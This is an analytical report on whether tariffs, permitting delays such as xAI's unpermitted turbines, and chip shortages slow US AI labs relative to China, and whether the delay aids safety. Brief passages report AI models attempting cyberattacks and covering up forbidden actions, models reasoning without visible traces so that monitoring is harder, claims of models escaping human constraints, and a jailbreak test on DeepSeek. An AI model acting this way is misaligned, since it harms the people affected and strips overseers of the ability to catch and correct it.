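
### Do tariffs price out smaller labs?

Axios predicted in 2025 that a trade war would hurt small AI firms most. This is plausible, but a tariff raises everyone's costs by the same percentage, so small firms would be hurt more only if they were less able to find the extra money. The American tariffs in force at the end of 2025 added at most 3.6% to the cost of a data centre. The 30% rise in rental prices matters far more to a small lab. A lab with a fixed budget can now rent 23% less compute, which is equivalent to losing more than three months of growth if compute grows 2.5-fold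 a year. A larger lab that signed a multi-year contract in 2025 avoids most of that increase.

If a full chip tariff still exempted only large data centres, it would hurt the owners of small ones most. But a small lab that rents space in a large data centre would also benefit from the exemption.

Some startups can still afford to rent AI chips. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, reports that the startup Reflection AI will pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029, or $6.3 billion in total. At the price Google is paying, the monthly payment would rent about 18,000 chips, or less than 3% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. So a startup needs billions of dollars to get even a small fraction of a leading company's compute, mostly because of the scale of frontier AI. Tariffs have added little to that barrier so far.

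### Turbines first, permits later

xAI's data centres in Memphis are the best test of whether slow approvals reward companies that don't wait for them. The company began installing gas turbines at its first site, Colossus 1, in June 2024. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 of them, and thermal images later that month showed more than 30 running, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The centre represents opponents of the project, but E&E News' *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* also reports that xAI first sought permits six months after it began running turbines, and that none of them had pollution controls until then.

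According to Fortune (2025), local officials said the disputed exemption for temporary turbines lasted up to 364 days, but a lawyer for the centre said that limit had passed anyway. xAI removed the unpermitted turbines after the centre gave notice of a lawsuit in June 2025, and the county approved the other 15 two weeks later. When opponents appealed, the local pollution board dismissed the case as moot.

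The county took six months to approve the permit. If xAI had applied in June 2024 and waited just as long, it would have had its permit around the end of the year. The first part of Colossus 1 was running by September, so skipping the permit may have saved three or four months.

xAI then did the same thing on a larger scale in Southaven, Mississippi, where turbines power Colossus 2 across the state line. In July 2025 the state regulator told the company that turbines on trailers were mobile and temporary and so didn't need permits. The number of turbines grew from 18 in August 2025 to 57 the following May and at least 60 in June, according to a letter to Elon Musk from the Democratic congressman Pallone (2026), who cites court filings. Together they can generate at least 1,445 megawatts.

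xAI applied for a permit for 41 permanent turbines in January 2026, and the regulator approved it in eight weeks. xAI saved only a few weeks by not waiting for a permit in mid-2025 if the regulator would have been that fast then, but much more if approval would have taken the more usual time of about a year.

The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI in April 2026. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it threatened AI innovation and also national security, because the military uses xAI's Grok models. The court refused. On 30 October the judge also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources, according to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026). The judge accepted that the regulator had told xAI how it interpreted the law, so xAI's conduct looks less like open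 defiance than the plaintiffs suggest. The case continues.

The fines alone probably wouldn't deter a company in xAI's position. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines in the original complaint as one violation and imposed the maximum fine for a year, the total would be about $1.2 billion. Anthropic pays SpaceX slightly more than that each month for compute. An order to switch off the turbines would hurt xAI far more. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* lists such an order among the plaintiffs' demands.

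So far, building first has worked for xAI. Few other companies can do the same, because it requires tolerant local officials and turbines that are ready to move. According to Pallone, Musk recently spent about $1 billion on a company that owns one of the world's largest fleets of mobile turbines.

### Who uses the Colossus sites?

xAI built these sites to train Grok, but other developers now use much of the capacity. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Google's 110,000 chips, available from October 2026, add about another 280,000. Bavto (2026) reports that SpaceX has also sold $6.7 billion of computing over six months from October. At Google's price, that would be roughly 340,000 H100-equivalents.

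Including Reflection AI's small share, outside customers would be renting about 950,000 H100-equivalents, plus whatever Anthropic uses at Colossus 2. The two sites had about 1.8 million in November, so SpaceX may have leased out half or more. The estimate is rough because some of the leased chips could be elsewhere.

SpaceX now earns more than half its revenue by renting compute to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Musk has warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI. The turbines in Southaven may therefore have sped up Anthropic's and Google's work as well as xAI's. A company can gain from a supplier's willingness to skip permits without taking that risk itself.

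The rent from Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI also supports xAI, because it brings in about $28 billion a year that SpaceX can spend on more chips. Even if SpaceX has leased out half of both sites, it has about 0.9 million H100-equivalents left, more than xAI used at the end of 2025. According to SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), xAI was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. According to the same filing, either side can end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice, although they run to May 2029.

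### Projects that move abroad

Frictions can also change where a company builds. In his letter *The Impact of U.S. Tariffs on AI*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng predicts that the 2025 tariffs will encourage data centre construction around the world. He argues that processing now costs much more than sending data, so a data centre no longer has to be close to its users.

A local restriction can shift data centre construction to a neighbouring country, as happened with Singapore. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their demands on land and electricity, and reopened applications on a small scale in 2022. Developers turned to Johor, across the strait in Malaysia, which had very few data centres and became one of Southeast Asia's main clusters.

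The Gulf is a less clear example of a place that gains from American frictions. In May 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, but cheap energy, local money and diplomacy explain that choice at least as well as American permitting delays do. Counts of cancelled American projects can't show how many have moved abroad.

Moving a data centre has different consequences from changing who develops the AI. If OpenAI runs a model in Abu Dhabi instead of Texas, the same people decide how to test it and when to release it. But the host government controls the land and power supply, and American courts and inspectors have less reach over the building. Storing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) at another site also gives thieves another target. The United States keeps some control over security there because exporting advanced chips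 requires a licence, to which it can attach conditions.

If one American developer loses ground to another, the data centres stay under the same laws, but a different company decides how much testing is enough. Which company decides probably matters more than location for risks that come from the model itself, though location may matter more for theft or seizure of a model.

### Are the winners more cautious?

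There are no good measures of how cautious an AI developer is. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities each company tests for and the protections it promises if it finds them. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a framework, so having one is little evidence that a company is cautious. Each company also sets its own thresholds for these protections and can revise them.

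Independent ratings do differ between companies. In the December 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta grades in the D range. These grades are a year old and predate xAI's merger with SpaceX. They rely heavily on what companies disclose, so a company can improve its grade by publishing more without becoming more careful. They also can't show what a company will do when a rival is about to release a better model.

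The turbine dispute is also weak evidence of how xAI tests its models. It shows that xAI accepts legal and environmental risks to move quickly, and that attitude might carry over to testing, but air permits and AI safety involve different staff and different dangers.

If the ratings are roughly right, the 2026 shortage favoured the more cautious companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic gained compute while xAI leased much of its own to others. OpenAI and Anthropic gained because their revenue was growing fast, and a careless company with the same revenue would have gained just as much.

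If a shortage pushes out smaller labs, the remaining developers may feel safer spending another month on testing because they have fewer rivals, and regulators would have fewer companies to inspect. But two closely matched companies can race as hard as five, and outside researchers would have fewer independent labs to work for. The labs most likely to be pushed out are also well behind the frontier, so losing them would probably do little to ease competition between the leaders.

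Companies with better safety grades may not keep their advantage. Meta can pay for compute from its advertising profits whatever its safety grade, and SpaceX could take back Anthropic's share of Colossus within three months and use it to train Grok.

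## Do frictions in the United States help China catch up?

Frictions in the United States help China catch up a little. They have probably delayed American developers by two to four weeks, while the American lead over Chinese developers is roughly six to nine months. A delay of a year could erase that lead, but Chinese developers have far less compute and learn a lot from American models, so they might struggle to keep advancing on their own. American export controls affect the gap much more than tariffs or permitting delays do.

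### How far behind is China?

The United States has six or seven times as much AI compute as China. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, gives a ratio of six, counting all the compute available to Chinese firms. The China analyst Dan Wang gives a ratio of seven in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. If China's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach today's American level in about two years.

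The gap between the two countries' largest sites is about as wide. Huawei, China's biggest AI chip designer, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the site's capacity from the cooling units visible in satellite images. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI servers, and three showed signs of operating, such as moving fans. They inferred from Huawei's chip sales that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to roughly 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older Huawei chips.

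That comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, the largest American site. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at a single site doubles every seven months, so a 14-fold gap equals about 27 months of growth, or 21 to 35 months across the range for Horinger. Comparing sites directly gives a similar lag, since Horinger is still smaller than the American leader was 26 months earlier, when the first Colossus opened with 100,000 H100s in September 2024.

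Horinger will probably fall further behind. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion should have about 26 times as many. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). If those chips perform as Epoch AI assumes for Horinger, 160,000 of them would equal about 78,000 H100s, less than 5% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

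The gap in models is much smaller. In September, Volz and Metz (2026) of the New York Times wrote in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that Western experts generally put the American lead at around six months. Wang puts it at six to nine months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports a performance gap of about 3%, the lowest on record. These figures may be consistent, because a small difference in test scores can represent several months of progress when the best models all score highly.

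Chinese developers have kept the model gap with the United States short partly by renting American chips abroad and learning from American models. China could also narrow the gap without any new chips by pooling the ones it has in a national project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that a model depends on the compute in a single project, not on a country's total, and that both countries divide their compute among many companies.

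### Which country does each friction slow?

| Friction | American developers | Chinese developers | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tariffs, slow permits and local bans | Dearer or later sites | Almost no effect | Narrows |
| Waits for transformers and gas turbines | Later sites | Small effect | Narrows |
| Shortages of memory and packaging | Fewer chips | Fewer chips | Changes little, or widens |
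| US export controls | Paperwork and lost sales | Fewer and weaker chips | Widens |

Memory is scarce everywhere, and Huawei also faces American rules that have restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. The ratio should fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but by then Nvidia will get nine times as much computing as Huawei out of each gigabyte, up from almost three times now. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total compute output at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

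China has the advantage in electricity. Its energy regulator reported about 429 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2024, while American developers added about 49. China also has the world's largest transformer industry and relies much less on gas turbines, so the long waits for both matter less there. Electricity prices have fallen to $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Huawei can therefore compensate for weak chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix cluster outperforms Nvidia's GB200 system but draws four times the power.

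Plentiful power helps China little while chips limit how much AI compute it can build. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centres in China and 56 in the United States. The United States has about 2.3 times as much data centre power as China but six or seven times as much AI compute, which suggests that a gigawatt of Chinese data centres holds about a third as much AI compute as an American gigawatt. Weaker chips explain part of the difference, and a larger share of ordinary servers in Chinese data centres might also contribute.

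Chinese AI sites don't seem to be built unusually fast. The first building at Horinger started running 20 months after land clearing began. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), American projects move faster than those in most other countries, though grid limits, permitting rules and political opposition are eroding that advantage. If these obstacles persist until China can make enough chips, China's surplus power will matter much more.

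### Export controls and rented chips

The United States both loosened and tightened its policy on chip sales to China in 2026. In January the Commerce Department began considering licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*. Exporters have to show that a sale won't reduce the supply to American customers. Sales could still be large. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

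Chinese developers could also rent advanced chips in other countries. A rule in force since 19 November requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company "significant" compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across linked sites. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American-owned buyers.

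The rule also applies to data centres that frictions push out of the United States. The owner of a project that moved from Texas to Malaysia could once have rented its chips to a Chinese developer, but would now need a licence to do so on a large scale.

Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The article relies on unnamed sources for this, and Moonshot may find other chips. But an added delay of six months or more would be far longer than any that tariffs and permits are likely to have caused an American developer.

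In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the American lead in compute depends heavily on enforcement. If Washington enforces the remote-access rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, the lead doubles from 6-fold to 12-fold in 2027. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, that doubling puts China about nine months further behind. Under a looser policy that lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the lead falls to between 3-fold and 5-fold by 2030. By comparison, a one-month American delay removes about 7% of American compute, which lowers a 6-fold lead to 5.6-fold.

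Opponents of tighter controls, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that such controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. Rhodium Group's figures give this argument some support. With strict enforcement, the US lead in 2030 is 17-fold if Chinese chip production expands slowly but only 5-fold if it expands quickly. Controls would therefore lose much of their effect if they caused the faster expansion, though China has strong reasons to build its own chip industry whatever the United States does.

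### Subtracting the delay from the lead

If American capabilities arrive two months late and Chinese progress continues as before, an American lead of six to nine months shrinks to four to seven. If they arrive twelve months late, China ends up three to six months ahead. The table also shows what happens if an American delay slows Chinese developers too.

| Delay to American capabilities | China unaffected | China loses half as much time | China loses three-quarters as much |
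|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | US leads by 5 to 8 months | US leads by 5.5 to 8.5 months | US leads by about 6 to 9 months |
| 2 months | US leads by 4 to 7 months | US leads by 5 to 8 months | US leads by 5.5 to 8.5 months |
| 12 months | China leads by 3 to 6 months | Level, or US leads by up to 3 months | US leads by 3 to 6 months |

These are delays to capabilities. A twelve-month delay to compute would probably directly set capabilities back by only seven to ten months. So even if China were unaffected, the result would range from an American lead of two months to a Chinese lead of four months.

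It also looks doubtful that China would pull ahead, because the United States would still have about 2.6 times as much compute after a twelve-month standstill. Chinese developers would have to build the world's best models despite that disadvantage, and with no stronger models to learn from.

Chinese developers seem to learn a lot from American models at present. One method is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another House committee, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The Republican chairs of both committees want tougher policies towards China, so they have a reason to emphasise copying.

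News reports from November suggest the same. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defences against distillation, and The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says this has helped to delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The report also cites the remote-access rule as a cause, but that rule had been in force for only a week and gave existing services a 90-day grace period. If the delay had already begun, the defences probably explain more of it than the rule does.

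How much time China would lose to an American delay is still a guess. A developer that copies a model released six months ago won't be slowed straight away, because it still has newer models to copy. The effect would grow as it caught up. Successful defences against distillation would slow China now but make its progress less dependent on the American pace later. A loss of three-quarters of the American delay therefore looks high for the next few years, and half seems a reasonable middle case.

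### Is the delay too small to matter?

There is a similar dispute about safety rules. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that safety rules cost too little to decide the race. He starts from a tenfold American lead in compute, which he equates to one or two years. He estimates that a large developer could replicate the testing done by METR and Apollo Research, another nonprofit, for about $25 million a year, while the next big training run might cost $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of about 1% of training costs. He allows another 1% for the next round of rules, and the combined 2% reduces the tenfold lead to about 9.8-fold.

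If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 2% of it equals about eight days of growth. Alexander contrasts this with chip sales. He cites projections that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 with no smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and less than twice as much if the US government allowed large exports of advanced chips.

Alexander also thinks safety rules might help the United States. They push companies to protect their models from theft, and location tracking for chips would make smuggling harder. American caution could also strengthen the people in China who argue for caution.

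In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan accepts most of these points but doubts that anyone can measure the burden by its direct cost. He says Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees but slows the business by far more than 2.5%. Compliance work slows every decision, may put off talented recruits, and tends to expand once a regulator exists. Krishnan doesn't measure the slowdown at Facebook, so his example illustrates how the true cost could exceed 2% but doesn't establish that it does.

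Krishnan also questions Alexander's claim that China is content to follow closely and win by using AI in factories, drones and public services. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he believes in superintelligence, and Beijing can redirect money quickly if it changes its mind. Krishnan argues that every month matters in a close race where AI soon improves itself.

Alexander's arithmetic also applies to frictions, but the results are less reassuring. A one-month delay reduces compute by more than three times his 2% figure, and a 25% duty on chips and servers could reduce it by almost seven times that figure. A twelve-month delay would reduce it by 60%. His comparison with export controls still holds for the frictions seen so far. His argument that safety rules might help does not apply to frictions, since the late delivery of an electrical transformer does not prevent theft or smuggling.

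Krishnan's point about slow decisions applies only partly, because permits and tariffs take up the time of lawyers and construction managers, while researchers can keep working with the chips they have. His point about a close race applies fully, because losing a month does the same harm whatever the cause. The risk that rules keep expanding also applies to local data centre bans, though exemptions have so far limited the tariffs.

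Frictions could also help China in the market for everyday AI. If scarce compute makes American models more expensive, more customers may choose Chinese ones. The House Homeland Security Committee found that low cost was already a major reason for adopting them. But Chinese developers would gain only some of the revenue, because anyone can run a downloadable model on their own servers.

### Are Chinese developers less cautious?

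The case for yes rests mainly on Chinese models' weaker safeguards and open release. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, tested DeepSeek's most secure model with a common technique for getting around safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers work for a government that competes with China, and the models are now old, but a gap that wide is hard to dismiss.

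Independent grades differ less clearly between the two countries. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got grades in the D range, and so did the American companies xAI and Meta. On this evidence, losing ground to DeepSeek would be worse for safety than losing it to Anthropic, but perhaps no worse than losing it to Meta.

China has stricter formal rules on AI than the United States. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register if their service could influence public opinion. But much of that testing is for banned political content, so a company can pass without showing that its model is safe in other respects. A national framework from September 2025 lists loss of control over AI among the risks, but it is guidance rather than law.

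The Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further in November 2026. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay makes it easier for Chinese officials to propose strict rules, but it doesn't require any developer to run a test. A country that is behind also has a reason to persuade the leading country to slow down.

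Some Americans think a bigger lead over China would make it easier for the United States to be cautious. Rhodium Group associates Anthropic with the argument that the United States can safely slow its own frontier work only if something slows China at the same time. Anthropic also says a large lead would help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from the controls it recommends. American frictions work against this plan because they shrink the lead without producing any extra testing.

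Open release may be the most important difference. Many leading Chinese models have downloadable weights, so outside researchers can study them, but anyone can also remove their safeguards, and the developer can't recall them after release. While those models are six to nine months behind American ones, American developers have that long to find dangerous capabilities and prepare defences before similar ones become freely available. A two-month American delay would shorten this warning period by one or two months.

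However, Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese developers had begun making money from the popularity of their open models, which gives them a commercial reason to keep the strongest ones private.

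## Is the extra time worth having for safety?

Tariffs, shortages and permitting delays have so far delayed AI developers by a few weeks, which is probably worth very little for safety and could do slight harm. A year's delay would be worth much more, but it would also put the American lead at risk. Its value therefore depends on who would take the lead and how much less careful they would be.

### The case for welcoming any delay

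*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), an essay published by AI Impacts, argues that a delay of even a year or two would matter a lot. Safety researchers would get another year's work done. Relations between countries change often, so an agreement that is impossible this year might be possible next year. Public opinion can change within weeks, as it did in February 2020, so people might be willing to grant more after an extra year. If the value of a delay is roughly proportional to its length, two months is worth a sixth as much as a year, and the two to four weeks lost so far are worth about a twentieth as much.

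Grace thinks even a poorly designed obstacle could slow AI. She lists limits on chip production and trade as one way to slow it, and she expects that ignorant regulation would also work, since it slows other industries every day, usually by accident. Small obstacles can also delay a valuable technology for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. This argument is weaker for AI, because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to overcome the obstacles.

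Some writers welcome the frictions. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (Zvi, 2025), Mowshowitz attacked the US government for harming its own AI industry through trade barriers, neglect of nuclear power and hostility to foreign researchers. Richard Ngo, commenting on the post, asked why anyone worried about AI should urge opponents to stop "shooting themselves in the foot". Another commenter replied that Mowshowitz was showing people who want to win the race that their policies do not serve that goal.

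Thane Ruthenis, a third commenter, sorted America's self-inflicted losses by whom they slow:

- Losses that slow only the United States, or slow everyone, are good.
- Losses that slow the United States and help others may still be good, because the others would use the resources less well or for something else.
- Giveaways that help others without slowing the United States are bad.

By this test, slow permits and a worldwide memory shortage are welcome, and a tariff that sends chips abroad is probably acceptable. Ruthenis would rather have about three more years than a more careful company in the lead. But frictions have delayed frontier AI by less than a month, and someone who would accept a less careful leader to gain three years might not accept one for so short a delay.

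### What a delay costs

Delay postpones the benefits of AI as well as the risks. Grace argues that societies often slow down valuable technologies out of caution, and gives the example of an American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines that lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s. Strep A kills about 500,000 people a year, so the example also shows how much harm delay can do. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay from 2026, accepts that delay has downsides for people alive today, but argues that there is still a strong case for "building the brakes", meaning the ability to slow down if evidence shows that safety requires it.

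A rough calculation suggests that the benefits lost to delay matter less than even a small reduction in the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year, or 5 million a month. If advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, each month of delay would lead to 500,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save about 8 million lives in expectation, counting only people alive now. The lost benefits would outweigh the safety gain only if a month of delay reduced the risk by less than about 0.006 percentage points.

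A stronger objection is that safety researchers need the newest models. Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside AI models. Much of its recent work has been investigating misbehaviour in existing models, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Nobody could have studied those incidents before the models existed, so slower AI also slows safety research that depends on seeing what new models do.

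Lindsey also gives a reason to value delay. Developers currently catch many problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. This can make problems harder to catch, and OpenAI has reported a similar loss between two of its own models. A delay keeps models that are easier to monitor in use for longer while researchers build tools to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

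Safety researchers also lose compute when their company does. A one-month compute delay means about 7% less compute at any moment. If safety work depends equally on compute and labour, and the company cuts all research evenly, its safety teams get about 4% less done, which adds up to about two weeks of work over a year. The delay gives them two to four extra weeks, so the net gain is between nothing and two weeks. A company could avoid the loss by protecting its safety teams' compute, or make it worse by protecting its next training run instead.

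Finally, a delay can come too early. Grace describes a leader that can slow down only so much before a rival overtakes it. If safety research works better with more advanced models, the leader should save its "slowing budget" for later. If, for example, a month of delay cuts the risk by 0.02 percentage points now but would cut it by 0.5 points just before AI becomes dangerous, two months would cut it by 0.04 points now and by a full point then. A two-month delay would use up between a fifth and a third of an American lead of six to nine months, leaving less room to slow down later, when it would reduce the risk more. This objection doesn't apply to a shortage that slows every developer equally. Grace finds the argument plausible but doesn't think anyone has settled it.

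### What would two months or a year buy now?

Several pieces of safety work have deadlines that can be compared with the length of a delay. The nearest deadlines are American. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These commitments are voluntary.

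Anthropic's interpretability team now favours work that could help either immediately or in 6 to 18 months, which means between June 2027 and June 2028, counting from Lindsey's update of 3 December. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

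One finished project gives an idea of how long such work takes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to build an internal system that finds ways around its models' safeguards. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic set the goal on 19 February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027, and met it on 6 October 2026, after about seven and a half months.

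| Safety work | Time needed, or time left from early December 2026 | Share covered by a two-month delay | Share covered by a twelve-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors at six American companies | Under 1 month | All | All |
| Minimum standards for internal controls | Just under 2 months | All | All |
| A project like Anthropic's safeguard testing | 7.5 months | 27% | All |
| Interpretability work, earliest of the later results | 6 months | 33% | All |
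| Interpretability work, latest results | 18 months | 11% | 67% |
| Manchester Compact, if agreed by the end of 2027 | 13 months | 15% | 92% |

A two-month delay looks useful for the American deadlines, but only if a dangerous model would otherwise arrive this winter. If the model were due in June 2027, the companies would already have their auditors even without a delay, though a delay would still give the auditors more time to work. For a model due on 1 March 2027, auditors hired on 31 December would have two months to examine the developer's controls. A two-month delay would give them four months, and a twelve-month delay would give them 14.

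Likewise, a delay makes an extra research result available before a dangerous model arrives only if researchers finish it between the model's original arrival date and its delayed one. Suppose that Anthropic's interpretability results come in evenly between June 2027 and June 2028, and that the dangerous model is due in September 2027. A two-month delay would add a sixth of those results, and a twelve-month delay would add three-quarters. If the model is due in February 2027, a two-month delay would add none. The two to four weeks lost so far would add between 4% and 8% at best.

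These results would fall short of a full understanding of AI. Anthropic's team has moved away from its old aim of explaining models completely, as Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind did a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once wrote of the hope that interpretability could succeed before models reach "an overwhelming level of power". If that is the goal, any delay to the models helps. But a few extra months would now mainly lead to better monitoring, and Anthropic's team doesn't yet consider its monitoring tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

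Governments might also do less with extra time than the table implies, because AI incidents often prompt them to act, and those incidents may come later if AI advances more slowly. For example, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI after an incident in July 2026, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). If half of all safety progress depends on new models or incidents, a two-month delay adds only about one month of safety progress.

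### How do frictions differ from a deliberate slowdown?

Proposals for deliberate restraint range from limits on data centres to limits on AI itself. On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop construction of new AI data centres. Sanders' office calls it a "reasonable pause" in AI development for the safety of humanity in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, the ban would cover sites above 20 megawatts that use high-performance racks or liquid cooling, and also sites that develop or run AI models at scale.

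In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries halt dangerous advances in AI but keep using today's systems. The AI Futures Project has also published a plan for delaying superintelligence, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, discussed with Lawfare.

| | Incidental friction | Data centre bill | International agreement |
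|---|---|---|---|
| When it starts | When trade disputes, shortages or local politics happen to cause it | When Congress passes it | When enough countries sign, ideally before AI becomes dangerous |
| What it slows | Anything that needs chips, power or land | New AI data centres | Dangerous advances in AI |
| When it ends | When the duty, shortage or queue ends | When Congress passes a list of other laws | When AI development can proceed without the main risks |
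| Who can end it early | The government for a tariff, nobody for a shortage | Congress | The countries that signed |
| Who must use the time for safety | Nobody | Congress has to pass safety laws | Depends on the terms |

The last row matters most. Waiting for an electrical transformer gives a company no more reason to fund safety research, and neither would the proposed ban, though the bill does at least put pressure on Congress. The ban would last until Congress required government review of AI products before release and passed rules on jobs, electricity prices, subsidies and union labour. A dispute over subsidies could therefore keep the ban in force even after Congress had passed a good AI safety law.

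Deliberate pauses can also last much longer than their supporters intend. *Resolved*, an article for competitive debaters, notes that eight American states still restrict the construction of nuclear plants. California's ban applies until the federal government has a way to dispose of nuclear waste, a condition that has gone unmet for decades. By contrast, when the government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater oil drilling in 2010, a court blocked the order and the government had to issue a new one. Incidental frictions have a different weakness, because some can't be ended quickly if they start to do harm. The president can cancel a tariff in a day, but no government can end a shortage of gas turbines that fast.

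Frictions largely avoid one objection to a pause on training, because they hold back the chips and data centres themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who refused to sign a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, raises the objection in a book passage quoted in *williamkiely's shortform*. He imagines a ten-year moratorium during which chips and data centres keep improving. At the end of it, a talented programmer at home might have as much computing power as a data centre.

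However, a slowdown caused by frictions can't reassure a rival. According to a copy of the bill's announcement on Capitol Releases, Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and in February Amodei said much the same about slowing down. Grace explains this kind of conditional offer with a game in which two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI, and if either builds it, there is a 50% chance of disaster. With the payoffs she chose, each player does best by copying the other, so both could settle on restraint if each expected the other to. A company that slows down because its substation is late hasn't chosen restraint, and its rivals know that it will speed up again as soon as it can.

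### How politicians and companies respond

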